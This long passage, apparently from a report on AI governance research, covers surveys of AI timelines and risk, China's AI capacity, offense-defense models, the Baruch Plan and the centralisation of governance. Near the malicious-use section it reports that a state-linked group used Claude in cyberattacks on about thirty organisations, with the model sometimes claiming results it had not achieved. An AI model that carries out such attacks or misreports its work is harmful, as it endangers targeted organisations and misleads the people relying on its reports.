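Grace and colleagues also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an "extremely good" outcome and a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. The 5% figure is a guess about something that has never happened, but it helped to show that worry about extinction extended beyond a few philosophers.

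Grace and colleagues also asked how quickly AI would improve after HLMI, which bears on how likely a decisive strategic advantage is. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within 30 years. Most researchers therefore thought a sudden jump unlikely but not negligible. Grace and colleagues did not ask whether a single project would make the jump alone.

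### Later surveys in the series

Researchers have repeated the survey several times, with some changes.

| Survey year | Replies used | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all jobs can be automated | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | no figure | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

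Dafoe's group ran the 2019 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported its forecasts. Respondents forecast when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast date was barely different from the one in the 2016 survey, although this target was easier and so should arrive sooner.

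They also resurveyed the 2016 respondents, using the original definition. For the 49 people whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The date also depends on how answers are combined. When Zhang and colleagues applied their own method to the 2016 data, the original date of 2061 became 2058. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgement calls behind such dates.

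The large shift in forecasts came after the release of ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in six venues, with a 15% response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted 14 months before. The wording of the question still had a large effect, with HLMI 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they named probabilities.

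Opinions about extinction changed much less. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace, who has led the series, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median, 5%, for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This answers the criticism well, but it also means the 5% comes partly from people with no considered view. Grace ran another survey in 2024 and in October 2025 described its results as "coming soon".

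In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. Under that assumption, no project would fall behind by slowing down. Even so, only 35% wanted slower progress, while 38% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. A joint slowdown would therefore have faced opposition even if it could be perfectly enforced.

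### The mathematics forecast and the proofs of 2026

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, which are easier to check than HLMI. The milestone for mathematical research required a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals, and to come up with the theorems as well. The median forecast among the 31 people who considered it was 43.4 years, or about 2059. Others expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in about 2050.

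On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which were chosen for their difficulty and importance. It carries a prize of $1 million, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026).

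Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

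AI was therefore helping to prove theorems far above the standard of a top journal about 33 years before the 2016 median date. This may not strictly meet the milestone, which requires a machine to work alone and find its own theorems, because Alpöge worked with Claude and a human proposed the hypothesis. That objection applies less to the 2023 survey, which had a separate milestone for solving long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. The forecast for that milestone was 27 years, or 2050, but it took three.

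Some of the 2016 forecasts were instead too early. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by early 2022, but researchers in 2023 still considered this a task for the coming decade. Simply moving every date earlier therefore wouldn't correct the surveys. The proofs also don't refute the 2061 date for HLMI, which requires machines to be better than people at everything, including physical work.

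Forecasts over shorter periods have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. The forecasters were a self-selected group, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

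The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026, before the Millennium proofs. It defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median year for this, if it happened, was 2050.

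The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

These errors matter for governance because institutions take a long time to build. A government that had used the 2016 median to decide when to prepare for AI mathematicians would have been decades late. Expert surveys have not reliably provided the few years' notice that Dafoe hoped for.

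### What Americans thought in 2018

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. After reading a short description of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. Most of the rest were neutral. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no more than a high school education. It was also higher among men and people with high incomes. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the less enthusiastic groups may be those whose jobs are easier to automate.

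There was much wider agreement that AI needs careful management. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% of respondents agreed with this statement, some versions of which also mentioned robots. The average in an earlier survey of the European Union was 88%. This shows demand for some kind of governance, but supporters of a national regulator and of a world authority could both agree with the statement.

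Each respondent then rated five governance problems out of a list of thirteen. The ones that scored highest for likelihood and importance combined were:

- surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties
- fake and harmful content online
- cyber attacks
- threats to data privacy

An arms race between the United States and China scored lower on likelihood, and critical failures of AI systems scored lower still. Americans also rated critical failures as less important than AI that acts against its users' values, which seems strange because the description of critical failures included accidents that kill at least 10% of all humans. Zhang and Dafoe think people gave lower importance ratings to problems they considered unlikely. If so, the ratings combine a problem's severity with its perceived likelihood, and are a poor guide to how much people would sacrifice to prevent an extreme but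 unlikely disaster.

The probabilities may also be unreliable. In another part of the survey, the average answers implied that about eight of fifteen global risks would occur within ten years, each seriously harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents may simply have favoured the middle of the scale. The same habit could explain why the median American respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028.

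More Americans expected such machines to be harmful (34%) than beneficial (26%), and 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that included possible human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but in both periods specialists were more hopeful than the public.

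Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether a short message could change opinions about the race with China. All respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a news article with one of three arguments: that the United States must stay ahead, that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all humanity. On average, respondents then weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race.

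People's answers on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The article about the risks slightly reduced support for military investment, while the nationalist and humanitarian articles had no detectable effect. The experiment gives little support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about talk of an AI race, but all participants, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was under way.

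### What AI researchers wanted in 2019

The 2019 survey also had questions about ethics and governance. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted completed at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%.

Researchers and the American public shared several priorities but disagreed about competition between the United States and China. On a scale from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important), researchers gave reducing the risks of this competition 1.8, their lowest score for any problem on the list, while the public gave it 2.5. Researchers who had studied in China rated it higher than those who had studied in Europe. Zhang and colleagues warn that some respondents may have thought the danger was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. Still, many researchers did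 not see this race as a priority, while FHI's theorists regarded race dynamics as one of the main sources of danger.

In 2019, 68% of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 48% in 2016. Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of safety research, which might explain some of the increase. But the 2023 survey used the earlier definition, or one almost identical to it, and the figure was 70%, so most of the increase was probably real.

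Of the researchers, 84% thought they should always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they should always share the trained model. 59% wanted institutions to review potentially harmful work before publication. These answers are compatible with the kind of restraint Bostrom considered in 2017, but the researchers were not asked whether they would accept it if their rivals kept publishing.

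### Whom people would trust with power

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organisations to serve the public interest if those organisations were in a position to "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". The scale ran from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Scientific associations and international research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while national governments and militaries scored lower. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than Facebook and the Chinese firms.

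The American public gave the United Nations only 1.06 and the US military 1.56, about twice the 0.73 that US-based researchers gave the military. In the 2018 survey, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI, roughly as many as trusted university researchers. 41% had that much confidence in technology companies to manage AI, and 26% in the federal government. An international authority would therefore have started with considerable goodwill among researchers but little among American voters, and the reverse would have been true of a project run by the US military.

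Zhang (2021) argues in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a review of this research, that the public deserves a voice because AI will affect it, and that opinion surveys can help to anticipate political behaviour. Researchers can also influence policy by refusing to work on projects they oppose. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military image-analysis programme, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the 2019 survey, 58% of researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer took it up. Survey answers are weaker evidence than resignations, but anyone planning a central AI project would need these researchers and might not get them if the project looked too military.

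Trust in an organisation does not show that central control would work. Researchers could trust the United Nations even if it were unable to find a hidden AI project or stop a great power from running one. The most trusted organisations also had little power over AI, so they had few chances to abuse it. Respondents rated each organisation separately. They were not asked to choose between a single world authority and several competing powers, or to say how much freedom they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

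Mass surveillance is one of the tools Bostrom associated with a singleton. Both researchers and the American public put preventing it among the five most important problems. In 2023, 73% of researchers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. A plan to stabilize the world by watching everyone would therefore be unpopular. Finding people to build it might be easier than one would expect from these figures, since only 20% of researchers in 2019 strongly opposed their colleagues' working on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies.

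## Studies of China's AI strategy and of attack and defence

A technological route to a singleton assumes that one actor can get far ahead of everyone else and that its technology can overcome opponents' defences. Bostrom argued for the first assumption in *Superintelligence*, and in 2017 he worried that some future technology would favour attack over defence. In 2018 and 2019, FHI researchers studied both assumptions. Jeffrey Ding compared China's AI capabilities with those of the United States, and Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled when attack has the advantage.

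### What Chinese sources showed

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many Western commentators took the plan as evidence that a unified China was winning an AI arms race. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) tested such beliefs against Chinese sources. Ding translated policy documents and parts of a book on AI strategy by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government research institute. He also collected figures on China and the United States and spoke with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions.

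Ding found that China's AI policy predated the 2017 plan. Earlier programmes covered robotics and AI, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. The plan was still ambitious. It set a 2020 output target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry, about ten times the estimated 2017 level.

He also rejected the idea that the central government controlled everything. The State Council assigned 15 offices to carry out the plan, and ministries competed for authority over it. Private companies, universities and local governments had their own interests. These divisions complicate any model that treats a country as one team with one level of caution, as the 2013 race model does when people apply it to states. If China pulled ahead, it would still matter which Chinese company or agency held the lead.

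Chinese officials paid close attention to the United States. Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment". Some analysts saw similarities between the plan and three AI reports from the Obama administration. Ding suggested that American policy might therefore influence China's, but he warned that Western readers may too easily assume that others see events as they do.

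Some people in China did discuss the safety and ethics of AI, contrary to another common belief. The Tencent book called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, and Chinese lawyers and officials debated regulation at its launch. But there was little contact with Western safety researchers. Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions.

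Ding used Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in a weaker sense, to mean a large military benefit from AI, well short of world domination. Even for that, he found mostly speeches and speculative articles by Chinese officers, and little hard evidence of military use. He thought economic growth was the main motive for China's strategy.

### An index of AI capability

To test whether China was winning, Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he estimated each country's share of the world total, using whatever figures he could find for both. He then averaged the four shares into an "AI Potential Index", on which a country with all of the world's AI capability would score 100.

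| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

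China's score was about half that of the United States, and China led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, had argued that data was the driver that mattered most. The index makes it possible to check how much more it would have to matter. If data gets a weight of w and the other drivers each keep a weight of 1, the two countries are equal when

20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6,

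which gives a w of about 5.2. Ding reported the answer as "over four times". Someone who thought data twice as important as each other driver would still have put the United States well ahead.

Ding called the index a first attempt and cared more about the rough size of the gap than the exact scores. Some of the figures behind it were unstable. China's share of worldwide funding for AI startups rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and using the 2016 figure would have given China a score of 14. Counting phone users is also a poor way to measure data for today's language models, which learn largely from written text. The index also treats the drivers as interchangeable, so plenty of data can make up for a lack of chips. If progress depends on the scarcest input, as in the simple formula from Dafoe's agenda, China's weakness in hardware mattered much more than the average suggests.

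### The gap in 2026

Hardware is still China's weakest point. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside can use, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

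Their estimate was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's database entry on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

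The gap is also large in chip production, which is a broader measure than a comparison of two data centres. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power was roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to be able to get more of the specialised memory that now limits its production, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times in 2026 to nine times in 2028.

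Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts this capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site, so counting only the chips inside China greatly understates what Chinese developers can use. Rented capacity is less secure because a foreign government could order its owners to cut off access. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) reports that China's main domestic advantage is electricity, which could help it narrow the gap.

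In October 2026 China also moved to protect its own technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run press, describes a draft list of 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The government would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, vital infrastructure or core government work. Many other technologies could still be exported under restrictions. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the most capable systems. It covers running restricted models overseas, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could still use them through a programming interface, which keeps the model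 on its owner's computers.

In 2018 Ding described China as welcoming foreign technology and talent while keeping its data in and foreign competitors out. The new draft would also restrict technology exports. This suggests that Chinese officials believe their companies have something worth copying, but it does not show how close those companies are to American ones. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that the Chinese and American governments agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi Jinping visited the United States.

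Bostrom measures a lead in time, so the gap in computing power has to be converted into months before it can be compared with his examples. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site. In 2018 Dafoe cited a growth rate at which the computing power used for leading systems doubled every 3.5 months. At that rate a laggard would need about 13 months to grow 14-fold, and at slower rates it would need longer. Whether such a lead would be decisive depends, as Bostrom argued, on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence, which these figures don't measure. The American lead is also divided among several competing companies, so no single project holds all of it.

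### When more investment favours attack

Even a large lead may not be enough if defence is easy. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied the relative ease of attacking and defending. Writers on war often express this balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces. That implies that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

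One of their examples is an invasion across a border with ten points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces, but crowding limits it to one unit at each point. Defenders have a natural advantage, so the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes.

Suppose each side has one unit. The defender has 0.1 at each point, and the attacker sends its whole unit to one of them. The attacker loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 there and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 through. The table continues the calculation.

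| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers lost at each point struck | Total that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

At first, extra forces help the attacker, because it can exploit more weak points. Later they help the defender, because few weak points remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

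In this model, a large enough defence also makes the size of the attacker's lead irrelevant. Once the defender has five units, an attacker with ten still gets nothing through, because crowding limits it to one unit at any point. To win, the attacker would need better technology, such as weapons that removed the defender's natural advantage, rather than more units.

The same pattern appears in a model of software security. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the expected number rises to 5 × 5/10 = 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Better automated tools would therefore help attackers at first and defenders eventually. Defenders might gain the advantage sooner if both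 sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, or never if programmers introduced new flaws faster than the tools could find them.

Some kinds of conflict may never reach the defensive stage. Suppose an interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying an incoming missile. On average, two missiles get through if ten meet ten interceptors, and twenty if a hundred meet a hundred. To prevent this, a ship would need interceptors packed so closely that they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure whether swarms of defending drones would do better, but thought they might because drones can hover and coordinate.

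The models are deliberately simple, and the paper's historical examples only illustrate them. In 1944, for instance, the Allies kept German forces spread out by hiding where they would land in France, and larger armies on both sides might have made the landings harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, although an engineered microorganism was Bostrom's own example of a technology that could favour attack. They also drew no firm conclusion about whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, argues that states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need expensive armies to deter one another and any wars are large.

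According to this work, the danger that singleton thinking saw in offensive technology generally depends on the particular technology and on how much attackers and defenders invest in it. Dafoe's agenda had already linked strong defence to a stable multipolar world. Under the scaling models, independent powers might have to get through a period when attack is easier before they reach that stability.

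### The malicious use report

In both models, the defender has the resources to cover every weak point, which many real victims lack. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered what criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might do with AI. The 26 authors came from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organisations. They included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

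The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues then did further research and wrote short scenarios to illustrate the threats. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The report gives their informed judgement about what could go wrong, but they did not measure how often attacks happened or estimate how likely each scenario was.

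Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims. They also expected new kinds of attack, including attacks on AI systems themselves, and thought attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. They applied these expectations to computer systems, physical safety and politics, where they worried about surveillance and targeted propaganda. They left out accidents and races between developers who mean no harm, which Dafoe later discussed as structural risk.

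They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on. They also recommended that the field borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people take part in the discussion.

The most contentious suggestion was that AI researchers might sometimes publish less. Brundage and colleagues proposed looking into risk reviews before publication, and into services that let customers use a model without receiving a copy of it. They worried that openness would help attackers, whereas Bostrom had worried in 2017 that it would narrow the leader's advantage. Brundage and colleagues also warned that companies might use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

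Large companies and governments would probably get good defences first, because they have the most to lose and can pay for them. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would depend on protection built into common products, often from the biggest technology companies. Brundage and colleagues noted that this would concentrate data and power further. Defence can therefore centralise power even without a world authority. AI could also help police stop crimes early, but Brundage and colleagues pointed out that this would not prevent abuses by authoritarian governments.

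Garfinkel and Dafoe, also at FHI, soon drew on the report's point that software is unusually easy to scale up, and so expected scaling effects to become more important. Caution about publishing also spread. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of harm.

The report covered the five years to early 2023, but one of the clearest cases of the cheap, large-scale attacks it described came later. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The model had done an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, which fits the report's expectation that the supply of skilled labour would no longer limit how many targets attackers could pursue. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and the model's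 output sometimes included results it had not achieved.

The case fits less well with the expectation that attacks would be harder to trace. Anthropic could see what the group was doing because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, and it closed the accounts. This supports the suggestion to offer access to a model without releasing it. But known cases are probably a biased sample, since an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private computers leaves the model's developer no record of the activity.

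## Studies of international control and of sharing AI profits

No singleton has ever existed, so researchers cannot check whether one would work, but they can study real attempts to put a dangerous technology under a single authority. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the United States made the offer and why it failed. Other researchers at GovAI compared existing international organisations, and a group there designed a way to share AI profits without creating a new authority over AI.

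### The Baruch Plan

Scientists worried about a nuclear arms race before anyone had used the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about one in 1944. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the US State Department asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out what America should propose. They finished their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in March 1946.

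The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own the world's uranium and other raw materials for bombs and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity itself. Countries could still run power plants on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons, although making such fuel is not technically possible. The United States would hand over its bombs in the final stage.

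The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. They wanted to spread its reactors and factories among several countries so that no state would have a big head start if the system broke down. This partly answers Bostrom's objection about putting all the eggs in one basket. But it also means the authority could not have stopped a determined host country from seizing the plants on its soil, so it would not have been a singleton.

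President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). By then he had made the plan tougher. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which would be "immediate, swift, and sure" and might include atomic attack. His version also let private companies keep more of the industry.

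Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process after giving up very little. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws.

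In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan got so far and then failed

Zaidi and Dafoe find it "amazing" that the debate got as far as it did. People had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so ideas that would normally have sounded naive became official policy. Prominent scientists campaigned for international control, and governments were already building new institutions, including the UN.

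Part of the support was cynical. Some officials expected the talks to fail and wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame. Secretary of State James Byrnes backed the plan partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Supporters like these were often powerful, and the plan might not have become policy without them, but they dropped it quickly when relations with Moscow worsened.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The cause most important for AI is a trade-off between transparency and security. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, American inspectors would have needed access to so much of the country that they could also have found targets for an attack. More limited inspections would have been safer for the Soviet Union but would not have reassured the United States.

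The order of the stages caused a similar problem. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Neither side wanted a deal badly enough to solve these problems. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and many American officials thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, but it needed only four. Groves controlled much of the secret information on the subject, so critics found it hard to prove him wrong. As Bostrom had argued, a clear leader has little reason to share, and the American case suggests that a leader has even less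 reason to share when it overestimates its lead.

The 2021 study is more pessimistic about the plan's chances than Dafoe was in 2018, and it does not blame Stalin alone. By mid-1946 the American government had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success required something much less likely, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

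The United States might also have tried to keep its monopoly by force. Several generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, called for threatening war. Bostrom cites American restraint as evidence that a leader may decline to use a decisive advantage, but the United States probably had no such advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe report that it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response. Restraint did play a part, because the public was tired of war, but the episode is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could win easily.

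### What the nuclear case implies for AI

Most differences between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. In the 1940s governments owned the nuclear industry, whereas private companies develop most AI. AI is already useful throughout the economy, newcomers can enter the field more easily, and outsiders have more trouble seeing what a developer is doing. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. There may also be no event like Hiroshima to persuade people of the danger in time.

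They judged, more encouragingly, that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than those of 1946 did, and that their interests conflicted less. That judgement has dated in the same way as Dafoe's 2018 view of relations with China.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that they relied mostly on American history, because historians know less about Soviet decisions. One failure can't show that international control is impossible, so they put more weight on how people behaved during the effort than on its outcome. They advise anyone who wants to control a powerful technology to build a coalition that includes hard-headed defenders of the national interest, to be wary of secrecy, and to expect governments to muddle through. They also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office, such as Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War,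 who made the case for international control to the cabinet just before retiring.

### One central institution or many

The Baruch Plan shows how hard it is to create a central authority, but not how well one performs afterwards. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for evidence in the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements. Peter Cihon worked at GovAI, which was then part of FHI. Matthijs Maas was at both GovAI and the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, and Luke Kemp was at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

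They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

| Consideration | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules |
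| Efficiency and participation | One body | Overlapping environmental treaties require separate meetings, reports and staff |
| Slowness | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Brittleness | Several bodies | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
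| Forum shopping | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another, then to the WTO |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

Hydrofluorocarbons show what can go wrong without a central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged their use because they do not damage ozone. They are also potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty worked against the aims of other environmental treaties. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

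Central bodies can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Because AI changes quickly, Cihon and colleagues worry that companies and governments would establish their own practices before diplomats reached an agreement.

Their discussion of brittleness is close to Bostrom's objection to singletons and uses the same image of a "single basket". A central body can also survive as a useless institution that blocks better ones. Lobbyists need to capture only that one body, although Cihon and colleagues add that a scattered system has a similar weakness, because only powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting.

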